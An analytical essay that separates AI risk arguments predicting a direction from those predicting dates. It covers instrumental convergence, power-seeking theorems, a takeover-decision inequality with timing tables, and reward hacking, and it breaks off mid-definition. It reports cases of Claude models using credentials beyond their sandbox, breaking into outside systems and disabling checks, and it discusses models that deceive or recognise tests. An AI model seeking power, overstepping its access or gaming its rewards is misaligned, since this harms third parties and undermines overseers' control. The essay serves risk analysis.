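# Which AI risk arguments predict only a direction, and which can predict timing

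## What separates a claim about direction from a claim about timing

Arguments for AI risk are arguments that artificial intelligence could do severe harm, in the worst case by killing everyone or permanently taking control away from people. One is that a capable agent has reason to seek power whatever its final goal. Another is that a system optimising a flawed measure of success will end up doing the wrong thing. Others are that competing developers cut corners on safety, or that societies hand over decisions bit by bit. Another is about AI that speeds up its own development. Most of these arguments support a prediction about direction, such as that the danger is greater if competition is fiercer. Fewer support a prediction about when anything will happen.

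Public discussion tends to mix claims about direction with claims about timing. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Hubinger also thinks that today's models are low risk, that the danger lies in self-improvement, and that nobody yet has a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

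The argument says that catastrophe is more likely if AI systems start improving themselves before anyone knows how to control the result. This predicts only a direction, and if it is true, it stays true whether self-improvement arrives in 2028, in 2080 or never. With numbers added, the claim becomes that the chance of extinction by September 2036 exceeds 10 percent, which could be badly wrong even if the directional argument is right. Hubinger offered that figure as a personal judgement, and it depends on beliefs about speed that the directional argument does not include.

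### Five kinds of claim

A cup of coffee cooling on a table is enough to show the difference between five kinds of claim.

| Kind | What it gives | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directional (comparative-static) claim | An outcome is higher or lower when some condition changes, with no account of how fast or when | The coffee ends up colder in a colder room |
| Endpoint claim | Where a process ends, with no account of the path or the date | The coffee ends up at room temperature |
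| Magnitude claim | The size of an effect, as distinct from its sign | In a room 5 degrees colder, the coffee ends up 5 degrees colder |
| Dynamic claim | How a quantity changes over time, so that anyone can compute a path | The coffee cools at a rate, per minute, of 10 percent of the gap between its temperature and the room's |
| Dated claim | A date, or a probability that something happens by a date | The coffee will be below 60 degrees by 8:06 |

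A claim can be sound without including a date. "Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer" is one of the best-supported statements in medicine, even though it doesn't specify when any person will become ill.

Real statements often mix these kinds of claim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside that of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. It gave Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction without a date, so his estimate has a magnitude but no timing. Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, combined a dated claim with a directional one in a warning published in November 2026. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Jurkovic put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 at about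 that of a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition implies that such a slowdown would lower the probability, but doesn't specify by how much. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) kept the date and the number but dropped the condition.

### How economists derive a direction

Comparative statics is a standard method economists use to produce directional claims. It compares a model's equilibrium before and after some condition changes, and ignores the movement between the two. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing in the model pushes for further change.

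Let x be the quantity of interest, θ the condition, and f(x, θ) the net push on x. The equilibrium x* is the value at which the push is zero:

f(x*, θ) = 0

If θ changes a little, x* has to change as well to keep the push at zero. Differentiating with respect to θ gives f_x · dx*/dθ + f_θ = 0, and so

dx*/dθ = −f_θ / f_x

Here f_θ is how much the push changes when θ rises with x fixed, and f_x is how much it changes when x rises with θ fixed. The signs of these two slopes are enough for a directional claim. Their measured values also give a magnitude, at least for small changes, but the formula does not include time.

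To bring time in, the model needs a law of motion, an equation giving the rate at which a quantity changes from its current state. The simplest one makes x move in proportion to the push on it:

dx/dt = k · f(x, θ), with k > 0

The constant k sets the speed, but it has no influence on where the equilibrium lies, because x stops moving exactly when f = 0, whatever the value of k. It also cancels out of the comparative-static formula, since it would multiply both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Suppose two worlds have the same f, but k is a hundred times larger in one than in the other. They have identical equilibria and respond to any small change in θ in the same direction and by the same final amount, but the world with the smaller k takes a hundred times as long. Evidence about equilibria alone, however good, therefore cannot reveal k.

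Economists distinguished early between where a system settles and how it gets there. HET Website's *Stability Theory* quotes William Stanley Jevons's 1871 remark that it is much easier to find the point where a pendulum will come to rest than to calculate its velocity on the way there. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1889 that the equations of exchange define an equilibrium but "afford no information as to the path by which that point is reached".

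The same division appears in much more general models. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) studies someone who chooses x to maximise a payoff F(x, θ) minus a cost of changing x. Suppose a higher θ makes higher values of x more attractive and, where x has several parts, the parts reinforce each other. Then, ties aside, x moves up when θ does. The result requires only that the cost be lowest when x stays the same, so the cost could be a fixed amount for any change or grow with the square of the change. The curvature of the cost governs the speed of adjustment, which the paper calls "an important but distinct question".

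They also prove that the long-run response is at least as large as the short-run one. This is the Le Chatelier principle, which Samuelson borrowed from physical science. So comparative statics can sometimes put the stages of a process in order, with the larger effect coming later, without giving a date for any of them.

### The correspondence principle

The formula has no definite sign until the sign of f_x is known. Paul Samuelson, in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), proposed getting it from dynamics. Suppose something nudges x away from equilibrium by a small amount u. Near x*, the law of motion becomes approximately

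du/dt = k · f_x · u, so that u(t) = u(0) · exp(k · f_x · t)

The disturbance dies away if f_x is negative and grows if f_x is positive, so assuming the equilibrium is stable means assuming f_x is negative. Then dx*/dθ has the same sign as f_θ, so if raising θ initially pushes x up, x settles at a higher value.

Samuelson called this link the correspondence principle. He wrote in the book, as quoted by the historian of economics Backhouse, that "one interested only in fruitful statics must study dynamics". He assumed stability because unstable equilibria, like a ball balanced on top of a hill, do not last, so observers will seldom see one.

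The principle uses only the sign of f_x from the dynamics. It does not use k, so assuming stability gives a direction but no date. Stability also can't be used to determine any signs in AI risk arguments that a process will run away from its current state, because those arguments imply that the state is unstable.

### The same direction at two speeds

Take the law of motion

dx/dt = k(θ − x)

In the coffee example, x is the coffee's temperature and θ is the room's. Since f_x = −1 and f_θ = 1, the equilibrium x* = θ is stable and dx*/dθ = 1. If x rests at 1 with θ = 1, and θ jumps to 2 at t = 0, the solution is x(t) = 2 − exp(−kt). We can now add a threshold, the level at which a gradual change produces the event of interest.

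| Event | Time for any k | k = 1 per year | k = 0.01 per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x gets half-way, to 1.5 | 0.69/k | 0.69 years | 69 years |
| x crosses a threshold at 1.9 | 2.3/k | 2.3 years | 230 years |
| x crosses a threshold at 2.1 | never | never | never |

Both columns fit the directional claim (x rises when θ rises), the endpoint claim (x ends at 2) and the magnitude claim (x rises by 1).

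Whether x ever crosses the threshold, the bottom row, depends on how far θ rises. "This pushes risk up" therefore doesn't imply "this will eventually cause the disaster", though people often hear it that way. When θ ends up near the threshold, small differences in θ matter a lot. If θ rises to 1.91 where the modeller expected 2, x takes 4.5/k to reach 1.9, nearly twice as long. If θ rises only to 1.89, x never gets there.

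Real-world conditions usually keep changing, rather than jumping once and then staying fixed. The HET Website's essay compares this with a ball in a bowl that somebody keeps shaking, which requires a theory of the shaking as well as a theory of how balls roll. Suppose θ climbs steadily by g a year. After an initial period, x climbs at the same rate but stays g/k below θ, so it reaches any given level 1/k years after θ does. The delay is a year if k = 1 per year, and a century if k = 0.01. Forecasting x therefore requires knowing k as well as having a good forecast of θ. This matters when someone can project a driver of risk, such as computing power, and wants to use that projection to predict the date of the harm.

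### What a date requires

To get a date out of an argument, five things have to be in place.

1. A measurable quantity. For the coffee this is temperature. "Human control over the future" has no agreed thermometer.
2. The quantity's starting value, here 90 degrees.
3. A law of motion with measured rates: the coffee cools, per minute, at 10 percent of the gap between it and a room at 20 degrees.
4. A threshold, say 60 degrees, below which people can drink it.
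5. A link from model time to calendar time. Somebody poured the coffee at 8:00.

The gap has to shrink from 70 degrees to 40, which takes ln(70/40)/0.1, or 5.6 minutes, so the coffee is ready just before 8:06. We couldn't calculate that time if any of the five were missing.

The fifth, a conversion from the model's steps to calendar time, is the easiest to overlook. Many models run in rounds, generations or stages. A model of a race between developers, for example, may have a "before" and an "after" without specifying how many months separate them. A rate of change per round can be converted to a rate per year only once someone has measured how long a round lasts.

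Errors in some inputs also matter more than errors in others. In the adjustment example, doubling k halves the waiting time, which is a large but predictable error, while a small error in the threshold or the equilibrium can mean that a threshold predicted to be crossed in two years is never crossed. Some people, including Hubinger and Jurkovic, give dates without writing any of this down, but a reader can still ask which quantity, rate and threshold they had in mind.

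### Events that happen by chance

Many of the events in question have no visible threshold. A war or a loss of control might come in any month, and the sensible quantity is then the hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Over a short interval dt a share λ dt of the remaining probability drops away, so dS/dt = −λS. Solving this gives the probability that the event has happened by time t:

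P = 1 − exp(−∫λ dt)

With a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, the integral is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the event can happen only once. Over ten years at the same rate, P is about 70 percent.

A constant hazard, however small, makes the event certain in the long run. This is the basis of a common endpoint claim, that continuing to take a risk eventually leads to disaster. The claim fails if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year, its integral over all future time is only 0.17, and the chance that the event ever happens is about 16 percent.

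"Competition raises λ" is a directional claim, and it gives no date without a value for λ. The formula can also convert a dated probability into the hazard it implies. Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade, taken as exactly 10 and spread evenly, implies about 1.1 percent a year. Twelve days after Axios reported that figure, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attached 10 percent to 2030 in its headline. Even if "by 2030" means the end of that year, the implied hazard is about 2.5 percent a year, more than double Hubinger's. At Hubinger's rate, the chance by then would be around 4 percent. It would be lower still if the hazard grows over the decade, which is the natural reading of Hubinger's view, since he calls today's models low risk and expects the danger to come from self-improvement.

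Jurkovic gave two dated figures, which together imply how the risk changes over time. Besides the 50 percent chance by the end of 2030, Faisal reported a 5 to 20 percent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. At the low end, the hazard is about 0.05 a year until then and must rise about fourfold, to 0.21 a year, to reach 50 percent by the end of 2030. At the high end, it starts at about 0.20 a year and must fall to 0.16. The range therefore includes both a danger that is mostly still to come and one that is already near its peak. This arithmetic is rough because the two figures describe slightly different outcomes.

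### When even the sign is open

Direction becomes harder to predict once several quantities affect one another. Christensen (2016), in *Comparative Statics and Heterogeneity*, splits the total effect of a change into two parts that can have opposite signs: a partial effect, which holds everything else fixed, and an interactions effect, which comes from everyone's responses to everyone else.

In a simple example, a new tram stop brings one café 1 extra unit of trade and a second café on the same street 3 extra units, and each café loses half a unit for every extra unit the other serves. At equilibrium, the second café is up by 3.33 units and the first is down by 0.67, although the tram stop sent it more customers. This equilibrium is stable, so stability does not guarantee that each variable moves in the expected direction when there is more than one. Total trade still rises by 2.67, and Christensen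 proves that the total must rise when, roughly, no single interaction is too large relative to the average. The same thing could happen with AI safety measures. A better monitoring tool makes each deployment safer but may also lead companies to deploy more systems in riskier places, and we can't tell whether overall risk rises or falls without knowing the size of both effects.

The formula dx*/dθ = −f_θ/f_x is also strictly valid only for small changes. *Global Comparative Statics via an Implicit Function Theorem* (Christensen, 2026) derives a condition under which the effects of large changes have the same sign as those of small ones. Where no such condition holds, a predicted direction that is right for a small increase in competition or capability may be wrong for a large one.

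Then there are models with several equilibria. Take

dx/dt = k(θ + 3x − x³)

At θ = 0 this system has three equilibria: −1.73, 0 and 1.73. The outer two are stable, and there the formula gives dx*/dθ = 1/6. At the middle one f_x is positive and the formula gives −1/3, so this equilibrium moves down as θ rises. A system starting at 0 would not follow it, because raising θ pushes x up until it nears the top equilibrium. *Comparative Statics by Adaptative Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* shows more generally that if an equilibrium is predicted to move in the opposite direction to the parameter, it must be unstable. Bhagwati, Brecher and Hatta reach a related conclusion for price changes in markets, where the direction of the full adjustment does not depend on its size or on whether the starting equilibrium was locally stable.

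That settles which way one system moves after a push, but not how two systems compare. One country might have θ = 0 and rest at 1.73, and another might have θ = 1 and rest at −1.53, because the second started low and nothing has moved it out of the lower equilibrium. The country with the higher θ then has the lower x, even though raising θ raises x in both. A model with a unique equilibrium avoids the problem, but *Multiplicity of equilibria and comparative statics*, which studies economies with production, finds that the conditions guaranteeing uniqueness are too restrictive to have much application.

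In this model, the lower equilibrium disappears once θ passes 2. A system resting near −1 then moves to an equilibrium near 2, so a tiny change in θ produces a large change in x. That change can be slow. Starting from −1 with k = 1 per year, x takes a little over nine years to reach +1 if θ is 2.01, and about ninety-one years if θ is 2.0001.

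## Instrumental convergence: why power is useful, and how much an AI would seek

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as power and self-preservation, serve a wide range of final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), used the thesis to argue that we can predict some of what a highly capable AI would do without knowing its final goals. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips makes none after someone switches it off, and it can expect fewer paperclips if someone rewrites it to dislike them. Most items on the list are forms of power or ways of getting it, so later writers often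 just refer to power-seeking.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence places no real limit on what goals an agent can have. A very capable AI therefore need not share people's goals, but it would still find power useful. People hold resources it could use, and they can switch it off, so it has a reason to take power away from them. The argument predicts a direction, that more power gives the agent a better chance of reaching its goal. It doesn't predict how much better, what the agent would give up to get that power, or when an AI able to act on this reason will exist.

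### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together.

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
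- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization, the easiest of the three to accept, is about what would help an agent. Goal Pursuit is about what agents actually do, so it needs premises about the drawbacks of pursuing something and about the agent's other goals. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow argues similarly in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire would help, but trying to become one would take too much time and might fail.

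Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how much power an AI would seek. Nearly everybody wants a salary, a few people rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. All these people pursue money or power, so a claim about direction alone doesn't distinguish between them. An argument for catastrophe has to show that the agent minds disempowering humanity so little, or wants what it would gain so much, that it would go ahead.

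The usual way to supply that premise is to argue that developers will build badly misaligned systems, which have goals that people don't want them to have. Training may reward a flawed measure of success, which a system can exploit (reward hacking), or it may instil a goal that matches the intended one only in situations like those in training. Thorstad grants that both happen but finds no example near the required scale, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is only weak evidence about how a model would act, since a system with bad goals could still give the right answer, and Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere that misaligned agents may have reason to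 deceive.

Some versions of the argument include a date. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises that lead to catastrophe by 2070 and estimates their combined probability. In Thorstad's restatement, the premises are that (1) powerful AI agents will become feasible to build, (2) there will be strong incentives to build them, (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, (4) some misaligned ones will seek power over people, (5) this will grow until all humanity is disempowered, and (6) that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking, but it would support them equally well if the date were 2170. The date depends mainly on a forecast of when the technology will arrive.

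### What the power-seeking theorem counts

The best-known formal version of the thesis comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Their agent is optimal, so it always takes the path with the greatest total reward. They define the power of a state s as

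POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the greatest total reward available from that state onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula measures how well an agent in this state could do, on average, if we don't know what it wants. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

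In a simple example, a cleaning robot can enter either Off, where it stays for good, or the Hall. From the Hall, it can stay or move to the Kitchen, where it also stays for good. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states in six ways. The robot is patient (its discount factor γ is close to 1), so its total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up.

| Off | Hall | Kitchen | Where the robot ends up |
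| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Hall |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Hall |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Kitchen |

The robot avoids Off in four cases out of six because the Hall leads to two of the three possible resting places. If each reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the Hall has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

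Turner and colleagues prove that this holds well beyond this small graph. Thorstad restates their main results for cases where the paths open to an agent from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another. Whatever the discount rate, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards give the first state more power as give the second state more. Moving into the region with more options is also optimal at least as often as moving into the smaller one, provided no other action leads to either region. The two can tie. If the cleaning robot cares only about its next step, it compares Off with the Hall and ignores the Kitchen, so it avoids Off in only three cases out of six.

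The theorem answers critics who suspected that people worried about power-seeking were projecting human drives onto machines, because the tendency comes from the shape of the graph. But it gives no rate or date, since its steps have no length in days and its agent is optimal from the start rather than becoming more capable over time. "Most reward functions" refers to a share of the possible assignments of rewards, not a share of the AI systems people will build or a chance per year. Turner and colleagues write that they "make no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

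The share also depends on how the graph is drawn. If the robot can settle in any of 99 rooms, Off is the best state in only 1 percent of assignments. Thorstad turns this into an objection by replacing Off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 98 dream states and only two rooms, a patient robot goes to Dreamland in 98 percent of assignments. If the counting argument is sound, developers can make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat the dream states as little different from being off, we can predict little about its behavior from the number of states.

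Thorstad also objects that counting reassignments of rewards doesn't measure how easily training could produce each one. If we swap the preferences of a person who would help an old woman across the street, we can describe someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean the helper nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of bad reassignments without making a bad character much more likely. To turn Turner and colleagues' count into a forecast, someone would have to measure which goals real training tends to produce.

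An agent that avoids shutdown also won't necessarily try to take over the world. It could avoid shutdown in order to save the whales, for example. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but the theorems Thorstad restates don't show this.

### Predicting choices without knowing the goals

Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis under assumptions that seem favorable to it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that is perfectly rational and whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts available in a one-off decision.

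Sia's choices do show some biases once it has more options or makes a series of choices. It is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act that could lead almost anywhere is an average over many outcomes, some that Sia likes and some that it dislikes, so such an act is rarely the best or worst option, while an act with a predictable result is more often one or the other. As a result, in one of Gallow's examples, the chances of Sia choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent. Sia also tends to keep its present desires in many decisions, and to favour choices that lead to further choices. Suppose it can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine other prizes on later days. Today's prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

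Gallow doubts that any of this is enough to predict catastrophe, since a bias can make one choice more likely than another while leaving both unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not likely to pick either. A bias towards having more choices is also not a bias towards survival. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another decision, and the safe option ends the game, Sia is more likely to play than to stop.

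A reader who commented on Gallow's draft replied that comparing two complete plans is the wrong test, because any two plans can be evenly matched while nearly all the best plans begin with the same move. In the prize game, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but waiting is still the best first move nine times in ten. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, in which an agent can change any number by 0.01 at each step, or spend one early step on better technology and change numbers by 0.1 from then on. With a million steps to go, most random desires would seem to favour the upgrade. Gallow answered that seeking power has two opposing effects, since it opens up more plans but may also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect is larger. Neither effect is present in the reader's example, because the world is predictable and the number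 of actions never changes. The upgrade still looks worthwhile there, although the reader gave no proof.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis using decision trees. At each point in a tree, the agent can choose among a set of lotteries over final outcomes. If one path offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first path. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. Under some idealising assumptions, survival, information and all-purpose resources count as power in one or other of these senses, so the argument covers several items on Bostrom's list.

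Real choices usually create some opportunities and remove others, in which case the options may have no ranking by power. Tarsney proves this with an example, a simple version of which has three possible outcomes. A "veto" path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 50 percent chance of each of the others. A "boost" path lets it raise any one outcome to 60 percent, leaving the others at 20 percent each.

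| Agent | Chance of getting what it wants with the veto | Chance with the boost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: likes two outcomes, dislikes one | 100% | 80% |
| Hard to please: likes one outcome, dislikes two | 50% | 60% |

Nobody can say which path gives more power, in a sense that predicts the choice, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No rational agent of the kind Tarsney studies would prefer any other position, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts more about an AI that could realistically take control of everything than about one among many competing powers, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. It predicts a direction as capability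 grows, but not when any AI will get that close to absolute power.

An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anybody suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when an agent must disempower others in order to pursue power.

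Tarsney's theorems partly vindicate one premise of the case for catastrophic risk, that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney sets out the other premises without defending them. One is that, if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, developers can't be very confident before deploying a new agent that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney also suggests that precise odds in a sense don't matter, because a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but the theorems don't supply the numbers needed to estimate how likely such an agent is to try when it might fail and failing would leave it worse off. Tarsney calls this the most interesting calculation still to do.

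### When an attempt at takeover would pay

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what that calculation would need. An AI has to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and the plans it considers have to include taking over. It also has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to happen and bring them about. For example, an agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

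If those conditions hold, the decision depends on five factors: how much the AI values its best option without a takeover, how much it values the result of a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way (its inhibitions), how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk leaves out most of this weighing because it is based on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. On that assumption, even a slight preference for ruling the world is enough to motivate a takeover. An AI that won't lie or kill can find a route that requires neither, and it has almost no reason to fear failure.

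We can write the decision as an inequality. Let p be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. Let V_success and V_fail be the values it places on an attempt that succeeds and one that fails, and V_comply the value of its best alternative. If it maximises expected value, it attempts a takeover when

p · V_success + (1 − p) · V_fail > V_comply

As long as it prefers success to failure, this is the same as

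p > (V_comply − V_fail) / (V_success − V_fail)

Inhibitions lower both V_success and V_fail, because the AI dislikes the steps involved whether or not the attempt succeeds. This raises the chance of success at which the AI would act. The inequality gives that threshold, but predicting when the AI would act also requires a model of how p changes over time.

In a hypothetical case, the odds of success start at 1 to 1,000 and double at regular intervals. If V_fail = 0 and V_success = 1, the threshold is V_comply.

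| V_comply | Odds of success needed | Wait if odds double yearly | Wait if odds double quarterly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 3.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 16.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 or more | none are enough | never | never |

The waiting time is d · log₂(odds needed / starting odds), where d is the doubling time. Doubling d doubles the wait. The starting odds matter less because they are inside the logarithm. If they were ten times lower, at 1 to 10,000, each finite wait would be only 3.3 doublings longer. Raising V_comply from 0.8 to 0.99, which makes the AI more content without a takeover, delays an attempt by 4.6 years if the odds double yearly, but by little more than one year if they double quarterly. If V_comply reaches 1, the AI never attempts a takeover, however fast the odds improve.

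An AI also waits longer if failure would be worse for it. With V_comply = 0.8 and V_fail = −1, it needs a 90 percent chance of success, which takes 13.1 years to reach with yearly doubling. Carlsmith discusses an extreme case from Bostrom, in which an AI wants to make one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has done so. If a takeover improves this AI's position by only one part in a million (V_comply = 0.999999), it waits about 30 years. Carlsmith points out that even a 1 percent chance of losing the paperclip in a failed takeover would make the plan much less appealing.

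Readers who commented on Carlsmith's essay disagreed about V_comply. One guessed that a misaligned AI would put almost no value on any option people would accept, because its values would hardly overlap with theirs. This is the top row of the table, where the AI makes its attempt early, when it gives itself only a 1 percent chance of success. If that estimate is right, 99 in 100 such attempts fail. An AI with more to lose waits longer and is much more likely to succeed when it tries. The same commenter expected that efforts to steer an AI towards harmless plans would produce plans that look harmless but slowly shift the balance of power in its favour.

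Another commenter argued that an AI with strange values could sell its services, grow rich legally and buy as many paperclips as it liked, without the losses and risks of a war. The commenter added that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink. In the model, that can prevent the AI from ever attempting takeover. Suppose V_comply starts at 0.8, and the gap between V_success and V_comply halves each time the odds of success double. The odds needed rise from 4 to 9, then 19, then 39, slightly more than doubling each time, so the AI's actual odds never catch up. A third commenter replied that a takeover need not involve a war, since an AI might gain control through persuasion or legal lobbying. Such routes would reduce what the AI loses by trying, and so could make an attempt happen sooner.

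Nobody can yet measure most of these quantities. Evaluators can test abilities that a takeover would need, such as breaking into computer networks, and track how fast those abilities improve. Converting test scores into odds of a successful takeover requires a model of how people, companies and other AI systems would respond. The inequality also uses the AI's own estimate of those odds, which could be wrong. The three values matter only relative to one another, so evaluators could in principle infer them from the AI's choices between smaller gambles. But an AI that knows it is being tested may choose differently than it would when the stakes are real. People can change some of what makes failure bad for the AI, for example by improving their chances of detecting an attempt, but they can't directly measure how bad the AI considers failure to be.

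### Models that use access nobody gave them

Evaluators can count how often models use files, passwords or network connections that nobody gave them. Doing so is a mild form of power-seeking, because extra access helps with many tasks. These counts allow a rough check on whether power-seeking rises with capability. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in well over a third of scenarios, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in about 3 percent.

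Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in Mythos 5.2's coding, reasoning and vision, as well as a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the model is better at finding software vulnerabilities but less inclined to escape in controlled tests. Across these models, the tendency to escape did not rise steadily with capability. This counts against reading instrumental convergence as a prediction that each more capable model will take more access than the last. It doesn't contradict the thesis as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it, since extra access is just as useful to Mythos 5.2 as it was to Mythos 5. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

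The rate varies greatly with the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. All four happened during one evaluation partner's exercises, in which the models had internet access by mistake.

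A September 2026 Anthropic report that covers Mythos 5.1 gives a lower figure. The company's monitoring found problem behaviour, including cases with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. The behaviour served the user's task, and the company found no sign of an independent goal. This fits Goal Pursuit on a small scale, since the models took something useful to help with the job, but it gives little support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

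To get a hazard rate from these figures, we would have to multiply the rate per opportunity by the number of opportunities per year and by the chance that each misuse leads to serious harm. At one case in 10,000, a system that handles a million completions a day would produce 100 cases daily, most of them probably trivial. The chance that a case leads to serious harm is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, and it could change as models become more capable.

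A low rate today is also weak evidence about what happens near a threshold. In the example with yearly doubling and V_comply at 0.8, the AI makes no attempt for 12 years and then makes one, although its values never change and its odds improve smoothly. Counting attempts would therefore give no warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

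## Specification gaming: when optimising a proxy starts to do harm, and how often models do it

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a stated objective while failing the intended one. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an AI agent in a boat-racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Training pushed up the agent's points in the game (the proxy reward), but the designers wanted it to race well (the true reward).

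The risk argument generalises from such cases: if training pushes hard enough on an imperfect measure, raising the score stops producing what people wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version. A reward reduces many human aims to one number, so very different outputs can earn the same score. A flawed grader may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues expect this to get worse as models become more capable, but they don't predict how much optimisation it takes for harm to begin, or when that will happen.

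### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Let J₁ be the true reward and J₂ the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

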